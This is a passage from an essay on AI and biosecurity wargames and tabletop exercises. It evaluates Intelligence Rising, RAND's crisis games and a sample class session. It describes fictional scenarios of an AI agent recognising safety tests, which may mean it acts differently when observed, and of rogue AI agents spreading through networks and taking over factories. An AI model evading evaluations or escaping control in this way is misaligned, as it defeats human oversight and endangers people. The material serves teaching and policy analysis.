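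World Climate has a milder version of this problem, since members of the project team ran 29 of the 39 sessions. But players led by other facilitators gained about as much on every measure except hope, which rose more when the team ran the session.

### Do the games teach people or persuade them?

CSER says the first aim of Intelligence Rising is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". A critic could fairly call this persuasion, because the game achieves that aim when a player leaves more worried about AI, even if she could not pass a test on the subject.

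People can become more worried about AI without playing a game. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

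Of about 180 people present, 89 estimated both before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Their median answer rose from around 50 per cent to around 70 per cent, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The mean rose by about six points.

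The Harvard audience was already worried before the talk. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent to a similar question, though it did not include the assumption about companies. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the Harvard respondents also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Many players of AI games also choose to come because they are worried about AI. The Intelligence Rising conference games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed all took place at effective altruism meetings, where concern about AI is common. An organiser can learn very little from finding that players are worried after such a game.

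Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Their confidence also rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

Kestin and Soares think the rise in confidence suggests that people were updating their beliefs, but people who had been talked into a view would also feel more confident. The experts' answers are ambiguous too. They may have stayed the same because the talk contained no facts that were new to the experts, or because the experts already knew the objections. Knowledge questions might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the survey included none.

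The World Climate study measured players' knowledge as well as their feelings and their intention to act. Players whose sense of urgency grew more also tended to report a larger rise in intention. The standardised coefficient was 0.34, which means that a gain in urgency one standard deviation larger went with a gain in intention about a third of a standard deviation larger. The coefficient for hope was 0.19. Gains in knowledge had no significant connection with intention. A designer who wants people to act might therefore do better to work on their feelings than to increase their knowledge.

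Rooney-Varga and colleagues reply that feeling and learning reinforce each other. Players who were more worried at the start learned more about the effects of climate change, and so did those whose sense of urgency grew. The argument is reasonable, but all six items in their measure of knowledge about effects name real harms, such as rising seas and stronger storms, so someone who became more alarmed and simply agreed with everything would score higher. Gains on the other two knowledge measures, the cause of climate change and the build-up of carbon dioxide, had no significant connection with urgency.

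The designers' better reply is that World Climate doesn't tell players what to conclude. Players can make any pledge, and can even change the model's assumptions about how sensitive the climate is. The designers suspect that people accept the frightening results because these follow from their own decisions, whereas a lecturer's warnings might make them defensive. Becoming more worried can also be the right response to a fact, as when a homeowner learns that her wiring is faulty.

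I find this mostly convincing for climate change, because C-ROADS closely reproduces the historical record since 1850. Players of Intelligence Rising also see the results of their own decisions, but those results come from a facilitator's judgement and a technology tree in which the designers deliberately made progress fast. A player who "sees for herself" that AI could transform the world in ten years is partly seeing the designers' assumption.

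Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that players tend to arrive fairly confident about the future of AI and come to appreciate how uncertain it is. If so, the game has the opposite effect from the Harvard talk, after which people were more confident. An organiser could check by asking players, before and after the game, for the earliest and latest dates by which they expect some AI milestone. The ranges should widen if this claim is right. If both dates just move earlier by a similar amount, the players have probably picked up the game's timetable.

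A more direct test would run the game at two speeds. Half the groups, chosen at random, would play with the usual technology tree, and half with one that takes three times as long. Afterwards, all players would say when they expect the systems in the tree to exist in the real world. If the fast groups give earlier dates, the game's pace has influenced players' forecasts, even though it is not evidence about real progress. Facilitators could then explain in the debrief that the pace is a design choice, and ask again to see whether the difference disappears.

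### What may carry over to AI and biosecurity

An outbreak poses almost exactly the same problem as the bathtub. The number of people who are ill keeps rising as long as new infections outnumber recoveries and deaths, even if new infections are already falling. After students play an outbreak game, a teacher could ask them to predict how many people would be ill under several policies. These questions have right answers, so she could tell whether the students had learned how an outbreak behaves or had only become more frightened of one.

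AI games can also include questions like this, such as what a thief can do with a stolen model's weights, or why an agreement to stop training large models is hard to verify. Players should be able to answer these questions and give the best argument against their own view of the risk. There is no agreed answer to how likely a catastrophe is, so an evaluator can report that players' estimates changed but can't count the change as a gain in knowledge.

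The explanation in World Climate also seems well timed. Players make a pledge, expect it to work, and discover that it falls well short, so they have already asked for an explanation when the facilitator presents the bathtub analogy. Facilitators of AI or biosecurity games could copy this by having players write down a prediction of each turn's result before revealing it. In an outbreak game, the facilitator could then use a tested model to show players where they went wrong, but in an AI game the facilitator would often have to admit that the players' predictions might be as good as the designers'.

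## How should an organiser choose and run an exercise?

An organiser has to decide on the purpose, players, format, time, roles and briefing, adjudication, debrief and record, preferably in that order. Each choice limits the ones after it, so one who books a well-known game first may find it doesn't suit the purpose or the players.

### Purpose and players

Howard Foard of the technology company Booz Allen told the reporter Hurley that he asks clients who request a tabletop exercise why they want one. Hurley also quotes Brian Donohue, a security researcher, who thinks many organisers run an exercise only because they heard it was a good idea, and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with nothing to measure afterwards.

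A good purpose is one the organiser can check. "Raise awareness of AI" is too vague to check, but a teacher can find out whether students can explain what a safety test shows. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* recommends a limit of three or four objectives per game. One objective is enough for a two-hour class.

If a player misunderstands something, a facilitator who is teaching should usually explain it straight away, whereas one who is studying the player's judgement should write it down and say nothing. To test a plan, an organiser needs people who already know their jobs. If untrained students struggle with an outbreak plan, the organiser can't tell whether the plan is bad or the students didn't know it. In a manual on exercises for health emergencies, WHO (2017) recommends training staff beforehand and warns against using exercises to assess individuals.

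The players in a class are whoever needs to learn, but those in a study or a test of a plan should resemble the people who would make the real decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation wants qualified players, especially in games run for analysis, and sees little scientific evidence that uninformed players produce valuable new insights.

Organisers can mix experts with beginners or separate them. In a mixed group, beginners get quick answers but may defer to the expert. Beginners on their own probably talk more freely, but they can also agree on something false without noticing. A good compromise is to keep beginners together and have an expert at a side table to answer questions of fact. It also helps if everyone does the same reading beforehand. Staff need no AI expertise for the exercise in the National AI Centre's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026), which is for Australian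 organisations, but everyone is supposed to review the centre's list of essential AI practices first.

### Format and time

| Purpose | Suitable format | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Help beginners notice and discuss harms | Card game | Players may spend as long on unlikely harms as on likely ones |
| Show how rivals' decisions affect each other | Role-playing game | It takes hours and a capable facilitator |
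| Find gaps in a plan | Tabletop exercise | The people who would carry out the plan have to attend |
| Compare decisions across several futures | Scenario workshop | Players get little practice at reacting to an opponent |

Beginners should meet in person if they can, because a facilitator there can see who is confused. Playing online makes sense when people can't travel. Typed messages also leave a record, but players are more easily distracted online.

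WHO allows two to five days to build a tabletop exercise and three to eight hours to run it, with a third of the running time for the debrief. Even an abbreviated game of Intelligence Rising takes about three hours. Its co-designer Ross Gruetzemacher said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* that the team had spent a lot of time trying to make a shorter version and "it just doesn't work". A teacher with two hours should therefore use a game designed for that length.

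An organiser with more time could run a short game twice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* advises keeping most wargames cheap, frequent and small, so that people have more chances to learn and can try new ideas in the next game.

### Roles, briefing and adjudication

People can play themselves or somebody else. Playing themselves works well when the exercise tests a plan, because they already know their own powers. An invented role lets a student argue for views she doesn't hold, as in Judgment Call, but she has to learn the role first. NATO Allied Command Transformation wants facilitators to explain players' goals at the start, unless the game is meant to reveal which goals they would choose. A beginner's role card should also list a few things the role can do and anything only that player knows. Longer briefings add realism, but players may forget most of what they read.

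The UK Ministry of Defence describes four methods of adjudication:

- **Free:** the adjudicator decides from experience. Players can try anything, but the results depend on one person's beliefs.
- **Rigid:** written rules or data determine the result. Groups are easy to compare, but the rules can't cover an idea that the designer didn't foresee.
- **Semi-rigid:** the adjudicator starts with the rules and can overrule them. This handles surprises, though players may suspect favouritism.
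- **Consensual:** players and adjudicators agree on what would happen. Everyone has to give reasons, but a confident group can agree on nonsense.

According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, every wargame needs someone to make sure that players learn the consequences of their decisions. Jago (2025), in *Facilitating Professional Wargames*, disagrees about exploratory games. He thinks adjudication is rarely appropriate in them because nobody knows the answers yet, and that a facilitator should ask questions instead. This is reasonable for games about advanced AI, where a ruling may only be the facilitator's guess. Experts can argue about what would happen next and record where they disagree. Beginners usually don't know enough to do this, so they need fixed results and a facilitator who admits that the designer invented those results.

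Simple rules are usually better for beginners. Mouat (2025), who commands the British forces' wargaming school, quotes the engineer F. W. Lanchester's warning that a model can resemble the real world so closely that it is just as hard to understand. The organiser should try the rules on a few people beforehand and watch where they get stuck.

### Debrief and record

An organiser can start the debrief with an open question, so that players raise what mattered to them, and then use a list of questions to make sure the group discusses the exercise's purpose. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) has a useful list of questions for exercises that test plans, including whether the exercise met its objectives, which gaps it revealed and what should happen next. Mouat warns that winners tend to think a game was good and losers that it was bad, so players' opinions of a game are more useful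 when the organiser also knows how those players did.

The record should also fit the exercise's purpose. For a class, test answers and a sheet of each group's decisions may be enough. For an exercise that tests a plan, CISA wants notes on who made each decision, how and why they made it, what happened as a result, and who will fix any problems and by when. A separate note-taker lets the facilitator concentrate on the discussion. A recording captures more, but players may speak less freely. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a log that players can add to throughout the game, because they will have forgotten much of what they noticed by the end.

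### A two-hour session for 24 students

This example session uses a fictional company, product and numbers. A teacher should try it with six people before using it in class.

This exercise has only one purpose, which is to help students new to AI explain what a safety test can and can't show. In the scenario, a company called Tern has built Porter, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that books and cancels hospital operations. Porter has passed all 200 of its safety tests, and a hospital group with long waiting lists wants to use it in 20 hospitals.

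The teacher divides the class into four groups of six, and each group plays the same story at its own table. Within each group, students share roles in pairs, so no beginner has to play alone.

| Pair | Wants | Can | Only they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern | A sale | Offer Porter, limit what it does, run more tests | Tern has money for four more months |
| Hospitals | Shorter waiting lists | Buy it, refuse it, make staff approve its actions | They have enough staff to check Porter in only one hospital |
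| Regulator | Safe patients and no blame for delays | Permit it, set conditions, delay it | The regulator can't run its own tests |

A group has to choose between releasing Porter in all 20 hospitals, trying it in one hospital, with staff approving every action, and delaying it for three months. All three pairs have to agree. If they can't, it counts as choosing the delay.

| Minutes | What happens |
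|---|---|
| 0–5 | The teacher gives the purpose, says that the story is fictional and explains how to sit out |
| 5–12 | First test |
| 12–22 | Short talk on AI agents and how companies test them |
| 22–35 | Pairs read their cards and make one practice decision |
| 35–55 | Groups bargain and write down a provisional choice |
| 55–75 | Groups receive the inject, bargain again, and write down a final choice and a reason |
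| 75–80 | The teacher rolls one die for the whole class and reads out the results |
| 80–110 | Debrief |
| 110–118 | Second test |
| 118–120 | The teacher collects the papers and says where students can get support |

The inject is a memo from a Tern engineer. It reports that in 30 of the 200 tests, Porter wrote in its working notes that it was probably being tested, and nobody knows whether it would have behaved differently if it hadn't suspected this. The memo makes the test results weaker evidence that Porter is safe, though it doesn't prove that Porter is dangerous. Every pair gets a copy. Giving it only to the Tern players would be more dramatic, but if they hid it, their four groupmates would miss the point of the lesson.

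| Choice | Die shows 3 to 6: Porter behaves as it did in the tests | Die shows 1 or 2: Porter behaves differently |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 hospitals | Waiting lists fall sharply | Porter wrongly cancels 400 operations before anyone notices |
| One hospital, with staff approval | Waiting lists fall slightly | Staff stop all but a few wrong cancellations |
| Three-month delay | Waiting lists grow | Waiting lists grow, but new tests disguised as ordinary work reveal the fault |

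One roll applies to everybody, so groups get different results only if they made different choices. The teacher also reads out the column for the outcome that didn't happen, so a group that released Porter everywhere and was lucky can see what it risked. The teacher should tell the groups that the one-in-three chance of a fault is part of the fiction.

For the debrief, students come out of role and discuss five questions:

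1. What surprised you?
2. What did your pair know that the others didn't, and did you tell them?
3. What did the memo show, and what did it leave open?
4. Would you defend your choice if the die had landed the other way?
5. Which parts of the story would you need to check before applying it to a real hospital?

The test has four questions:

1. An AI system passes 100 safety tests. Does this show that it is safe, that it behaved safely in those tests, or that the tests were too easy? (It behaved safely in those tests.)
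2. The system seems to have recognised some of the tests. Does this show that it is dangerous, that the results are weaker evidence, or nothing? (The results are weaker evidence.)
3. Name one way to limit the harm if a fault appears after release. (For example, a small trial, human approval or a way to switch the system off.)
4. Should a company release this system? Give the best argument against your own answer. (Either answer can earn the mark, which is for the argument.)

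The teacher needs two versions of the test, one about a bank and one about a school. Half the class takes the bank version before the game and the school version after it, and the other half takes them in the reverse order, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for learning. Ideally, the marker doesn't know which answers came first. If scores rise, the class probably learned something, though not necessarily from the game.

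### What goes wrong in the room

Players who don't know what their role can do keep asking for permission or say nothing. The facilitator can explain the role's powers without recommending a move, as in "You can delay it, but you can't force Tern to publish its results." If several players have the same trouble, the cards need more examples and the class needs another practice decision.

When players have too many options, they go quiet and keep shuffling their cards. The facilitator can tell them to consider three now and return to the rest later. Before the next session, the designer should remove any option that doesn't help players practise what the exercise is meant to teach.

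A facilitator can steer the story without meaning to. Players start looking at her before they answer, or notice that the plans she likes keep succeeding. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this becoming a "dominant player". She can prevent much of it by writing down the possible results in advance, rolling dice in the open and letting a colleague make doubtful rulings. Jago advises facilitators to ask questions and keep their opinions to themselves. She should still interrupt when players drift from the exercise's purpose, since keeping them on the subject doesn't tell them what to conclude.

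When one player dominates, the others stop making suggestions once that player has spoken. The UK Ministry of Defence describes an American maker of armoured vehicles that used a game to examine a merger its chief favoured. The results favoured a different partner, and he had his team replay the game repeatedly with new assumptions. When he finally accepted the result, he asked why nobody had told him that his plan was so bad, and an employee replied that it was because the plan had been his idea.

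Staff at that company needed repeated games before they said what they could have said in a meeting. A quicker remedy is to have everyone write down a choice before anyone speaks, then hear from the most junior person first. The facilitator can also ask a quiet player a specific question, though Jago warns against picking on people and notes that willingness to speak up varies between cultures.

When organisers cut the debrief, it is usually because the game has overrun. Groups are still bargaining when the debrief should start, and people pack their bags before anyone has discussed what happened. The facilitator should set a finishing time for play and stop then, even if the game is in the middle of a crisis. If the session starts late, she should drop a round.

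An exercise with no stated purpose can be lively and still fail. Players ask what they are supposed to do, and the facilitator can't tell which digressions to stop. The facilitator can pause the game, agree on one question with the group and write it on the wall. Jago suggests a "parking lot", a list of important but unrelated points to discuss later. If the organiser can't state a purpose during planning, it is better to postpone the exercise.

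### Distressed players and realistic fiction

Wargamers want players to feel that it is safe to fail, and NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that some players refuse to make decisions because they fear judgement. A teacher can help by not grading students on how well their characters do. But an exercise may also distress a student who has lost a parent to an infection or who lies awake worrying about AI, and there seems to be little published guidance on helping such students.

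The organiser should describe the subject before people arrive, including any deaths in the story. Players should be able to change roles, watch or leave without giving a reason. A helper who isn't running the game can check on anyone who leaves, and the facilitator should stop play if several people are upset. The UK Ministry of Defence cites an Israeli army view that trainees have to fail and be surprised to learn. Players who know the subject in advance can still be surprised by the results of their decisions.

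Players should leave their roles at the start of the debrief, especially if somebody has played a reckless executive or a hostile AI, so that classmates don't hold the character's choices against the player. The teacher should say where students can get help afterwards, and check the next day on anyone who was upset.

Fictional material needs a label because someone may read a page without knowing it came from an exercise. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, opens with "It's January 2028", when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Somebody who found that paragraph in 2028 could mistake it for news. The risk is greater during a real emergency. The slides of *Simulation Exercise Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), dated 25 March 2020, include a real statement about the outbreak, but have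 "SIMULATION EXERCISE" beside the page number.

Organisers should put a label like this on every card, slide, email and recording, because people often photograph or forward a single page. Invented names are safer than real companies' names and logos, and facilitators should never post fake news reports on public accounts. Organisers should leave out dangerous biological detail altogether, because a label doesn't make it safe to share. At the end, the facilitator should collect the handouts and tell players which details were real, since the label doesn't separate fact from fiction within a page.

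## What do players' choices in AI games show about their judgement?

Players of Intelligence Rising usually race to build advanced AI, break promises in secret and leave safety work until late. The rules reward racing and give players a way to cheat, so sensible people trying to win might do the same. These choices are therefore weak evidence that people are reckless with the technology. RAND's games about AI crises have far fewer rules, but the written scenario also steers players in particular directions. Choices show most about judgement when people in the same situation choose differently.

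### Three people's memories of 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games of Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. They relied on the memories of three facilitators, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox, who had all helped create the game. The three wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who hadn't run any of the games.

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, with space for the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. They completed it for only 17 games, or 40 per cent. For the study, Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each facilitator listed answers to three questions, including one about recurring strategies and behaviour. They then met to sort all the answers into groups.

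The facilitators sensibly wrote their lists separately, but they had been sharing lessons from their games for years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their recollections aren't independent. The facilitators probably also remember dramatic games, such as one that ended in nuclear war, better than games in which everyone kept a treaty. The study mostly gives frequencies in words such as "often" and "in quite a few games", and most of the games have no form to check these against.

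The players were not typical of the public, so their choices are little guide to what a random group of voters would do. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences. The other 38 were for existing groups, including seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses, six student groups, four AI companies and two insurance companies. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so, and 14 more included at least a couple of people from one of these groups, so at least 39 of the 43 games had players with some expert knowledge. The players also tended to be young, well educated and affluent, and to come from Europe or North America.

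### What players kept doing

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They poached each other's researchers and chose projects that would speed up their later research. In most games, governments joined the race by giving companies money or contracts. In a large minority of games, governments competed directly, often after trying to take control of the companies.

In most games, players also used underhand tactics in private while criticising others for them in public. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research is finished, then carries on in secret. Players could have proposed strict audits to catch such breaches, but they rarely prioritised them.

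Government players mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data protection when companies were close to building radically transformative AI, the game's name for the systems at the top of its technology tree. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes shifted their attention to other goals a few turns later.

Players in company roles spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their own research effort into getting ahead. Near the end of the game, they rushed to do the safety research they had skipped, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy its system the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team did.

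Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly. When one did, at least one party with substantial research capacity usually cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In about a third of the most recent games, China's moves against Taiwan were mainly about computer chips and led to an invasion to seize the island's chip factories.

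Players also made more encouraging choices. In almost every game, somebody championed AI safety, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that some did so cynically, to gain soft power. Although no team with a finished system ever held it back, players sometimes paused development before anyone reached the top of the technology tree, and these games often ended better.

### Did the players or the rules cause it?

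The game's incentives can explain racing with little help from psychology. A company needs technology to win, and extra talent improves its chances of getting it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gets similar behaviour from a mathematical model with no human players. In the simplest version, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. When Root adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong aims, cooperation can become worthwhile. Players who race under payoffs like those in the simplest version may be showing only that they understand the game.

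The rules also encourage deception by letting teams keep their actions secret. If a secret move carries no extra penalty, a player needs a reason to act openly. Players also know roughly when the session will end. A company that cheats a partner on the last turn never has to deal with that partner again, whereas real companies and governments expect to deal with each other the following year. This may partly explain why hurried agreements often collapsed in the closing minutes.

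Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that government acts slowly by default. Players could have avoided this by regulating early or investing in foresight, but they rarely did. They may have lacked foresight, or they may not have known any good policies. The designers added a policy tree in 2023 that could help distinguish these explanations, but none of the 43 games used it. If government players act earlier when given a set of policies, the players in those games probably lacked policy ideas.

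Leaving safety until late may also be a good strategy in the game. Safety research takes effort away from getting ahead, and its main benefit comes at the end, when the team rolls to find out whether its system is safe. If research done on the last turn counts as much as research done on the first, the team has good reason to put it off. Real safety research might not work this way, because a company that discovers a basic flaw a week before release may have to start again.

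The players' refusal to delay deployment is better evidence about their judgement, because the facilitator put the choice to them directly and many of them knew the arguments for caution. But they had been playing for about four hours and probably wanted to see how the story ended, and waiting could have let a rival deploy first. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that wargames, unlike reality, give players a strong bias towards action. In a fairer test, the facilitator would promise the players two more turns if they waited, and tell them that their rival had verifiably stopped too. If they still deployed, the rules would be a much less likely explanation.

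Some choices clearly came from the players. Players for China and Tencent often planned as one team, though nobody had told them to. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did, although both could do so. Players for China also tended to be more consistent about safety than players for the United States.

Most of the players were American or European, so these patterns show how Westerners imagine China and are poor evidence about China itself. The facilitators say that running the games has made them more accepting of China winning an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They may have good reasons for that view, but Western players' portrayals of a careful Chinese president give it little support.

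American elections raise the same problem. Dice largely decide who wins, but players decide what the new president does. When a Republican replaced a Democrat, the players often abandoned earlier agreements and the game tended to end badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways. This is evidence that the players were unsure what such a president would do, but the researchers treat it as further evidence that American political stability matters for AI risk.

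Players' choices also varied with their backgrounds. People with technical training often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation or markets. Everyone played by the same rules, so the rules can't explain this difference. A facilitator who mostly hosts AI researchers could therefore mistake their habits for how people in general play.

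Players also frequently objected to a future in which one company becomes rich enough to dominate the world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this may be a blind spot, citing the East India Company's power in the 1700s, but they accept that the players may have been realistic about markets. Whichever side is right, designers learn something about what players believe when players resist the story.

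### How careful teams can still lose

Often, more than one team completes radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each team then makes its own safety roll, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. The odds below are illustrative, because facilitators varied in how they decided whether a system was safe.

Suppose three teams deploy and each has an 80 per cent chance of having built a safe system. If the rolls are independent, the chance that all three are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

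| Teams that deploy | Chance that every system is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 41% |

Three fairly careful teams would therefore ruin the world in almost half their games. To restore the chance of a good ending to 80 per cent, each team would need to be about 93 per cent sure of its own system. Someone who counted only the bad endings could easily think the teams were reckless, when the result comes from multiplying their separate chances of success.

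Players' decisions show more about their judgement than the endings do. If two teams are already deploying, a third team that also deploys cuts everyone's chance of a good ending from 64 to 51 per cent. Whether this is reckless depends on what the team hopes to gain and how much it fears a rival's victory. A researcher could tell players these odds, then record their choices and ask for written reasons before anyone rolls the dice.

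The calculation also makes two assumptions that the players can't test. The first is that the systems fail independently. If all three companies relied on the same safety method, their systems would tend to fail together. In the extreme case, either all three would be safe or none would, and the chance of a good ending would stay at 80 per cent. The second is that one unsafe system is enough to prevent a good ending. This rules out the possibility, which some people might expect, that two safe systems could contain an unsafe third.

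The same arithmetic applies to broken treaties. Suppose four parties sign an agreement and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it. All four will keep it in 41 per cent of games, and at least one will break it in the other 59 per cent. The finding that somebody usually breaks the agreement is therefore compatible with most players keeping it. Knowing how many parties complied in each game would be more useful.

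Facilitators may also encourage cheating without meaning to, since asking each party in secret whether it will comply reminds players that they can cheat. An organiser could test this by asking the question in a random half of the groups and leaving players in the others to raise the idea themselves. If the groups that were asked cheated much more, the question would explain part of the pattern.

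Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that real governments make binding agreements with strong technical checks and start work early on options such as nationalising AI companies. In their games, nationalisation was the best way to get everyone to coordinate, especially when international agreements supported it, and it was easier for the Chinese government than for the American one. But facilitators made American players pass extra checks before they could nationalise a company, so the Chinese advantage came partly from a decision by the people who later reported it.

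The facilitators also say that running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI. The games may have alerted them to a real danger, but the facilitators had helped design the world in which these wars broke out and had judged the moves that led to them. They admit that they steer the story, both deliberately and unintentionally, and would like other teams to build their own games to compare the results.

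### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's Infinite Potential games offer a partial comparison. These tabletop exercises last about two hours and usually have 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In many of them, the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on an emergency, and they discuss what to recommend. After a second briefing, in which the situation has usually become worse, they discuss it again.

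RAND's Girven says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". When the first report came out, he counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the scenario, beginning in spring 2025. In the first briefing, a cyberattack on robots, drones, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories for unknown purposes.

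Fifty people took part: seven current or former senior US officials, ten other current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The groups' makeup varied widely. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, compared with only one of the twelve people in the third.

In the first half, players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured |
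|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading |

Players noticed that they could hardly prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of essential services and isolating data centres the attacker might have reached. This is sound reasoning under uncertainty, and scenario planners similarly look for decisions that work in several futures.

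After the second briefing, every group wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also wanted international cooperation, including with China. The two groups that discussed what to tell the public couldn't agree on what civilians should do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others warned that civilians could wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

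The players said the government lacked a quick way to analyse an AI system and find out who had launched an attack. They wanted to be able to shut down selected machines with the help of the companies that make and run them. They asked for backup systems for services such as finance and health care, communications that a rogue AI couldn't compromise, and a private channel to China for discussing such an AI. They also wanted advance plans, including rules for fighting an AI and a way to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during an attack.

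The scenario made some of these requests very likely. Players who don't know who attacked them will ask for a way to find out, and players who hear that an AI has spread through the world's computers will worry about communications. The notetakers were also looking for missing capabilities and plans, including ones that players only implied, so almost any crisis would have produced a list. The details of what players discussed are more useful than the fact that they wanted help. For example, players who discussed building emergency off switches into large numbers of products saw that the switches could threaten security and civil rights, and that it might not be feasible to get so many companies to cooperate.

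### Same briefing, different advice

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence within a year. A leading American company then claims to have built it already and asks the US government for support.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players in six runs of the scenario disagreed about how to respond. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI endangering humanity wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Players also wanted a more aggressive response if they thought the first country to build such an AI system would gain a lasting advantage.

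These results show more about judgement than the endings in Intelligence Rising do. Everyone had the same story and nobody earned points for winning, so the players' differences probably came from what they believed. But the story opened with a Chinese programme to get there first, which encouraged them to think about a race. When they discussed what was slowing American companies, players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

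But Predd and colleagues can't show that the beliefs caused the advice. To support her case, a player who already wanted to confront China might have said that the first country would gain a lasting advantage. RAND could ask players for their beliefs in private before the first briefing. It could also tell half the groups that experts expect the winner's lead to last three months, and the other half ten years. If the groups told to expect the longer lead gave more aggressive advice, the belief would have partly caused it.

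The players mainly asked for a government that could check technical claims for itself. They had to decide whether China could meet its timetable and whether the American company had really built what it claimed, and they couldn't do either with confidence. At least part of this difficulty exists outside the game, because "artificial general intelligence" has no agreed definition. Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on the definition they used.

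### Unrest, job losses and other crises

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again acting as the president's senior advisers. In the games, China ran an influence campaign that exploited Americans' anger about AI taking jobs and their fears about its safety. The campaign then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

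The players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond, and thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber measures might not be enough. They wanted faster ways to identify who was behind a campaign, better communication between federal and state officials, and a system for responding jointly with allies.

RAND also reports that players attributed the success of the Chinese messages to people's existing distrust of the government and AI companies, not to the messages being convincing. This may well be true, but the success was part of the story and no real public saw the messages, so the finding shows only how players explained that success. To find out why propaganda works, researchers would have to show it to people and measure their beliefs before and afterwards.

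Another collection covers 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of its five scenarios were about energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula. The others were Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. In all five, AI advances faster than governments can manage it, and players must propose immediate and longer-term responses. RAND collected the problems, capabilities and plans that players thought would matter if public trust, the economy and technical control all began to break down.

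This variety is useful because a request that players make in both a Korean energy crisis and a cyberattack is less likely to come from the details of one story. But all five scenarios assume that governments have fallen behind, so players' agreement that governments need to prepare is weak evidence that they are right. RAND would learn more by adding a scenario in which the alarm proves false and seeing how many players still recommend drastic action.

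RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026. The two collections share the Business and Civil Society scenario, so they may include some of the same games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games played from October 2025 to February 2026, some of which may also appear in the other collections. Adding the totals could therefore count some games more than once.

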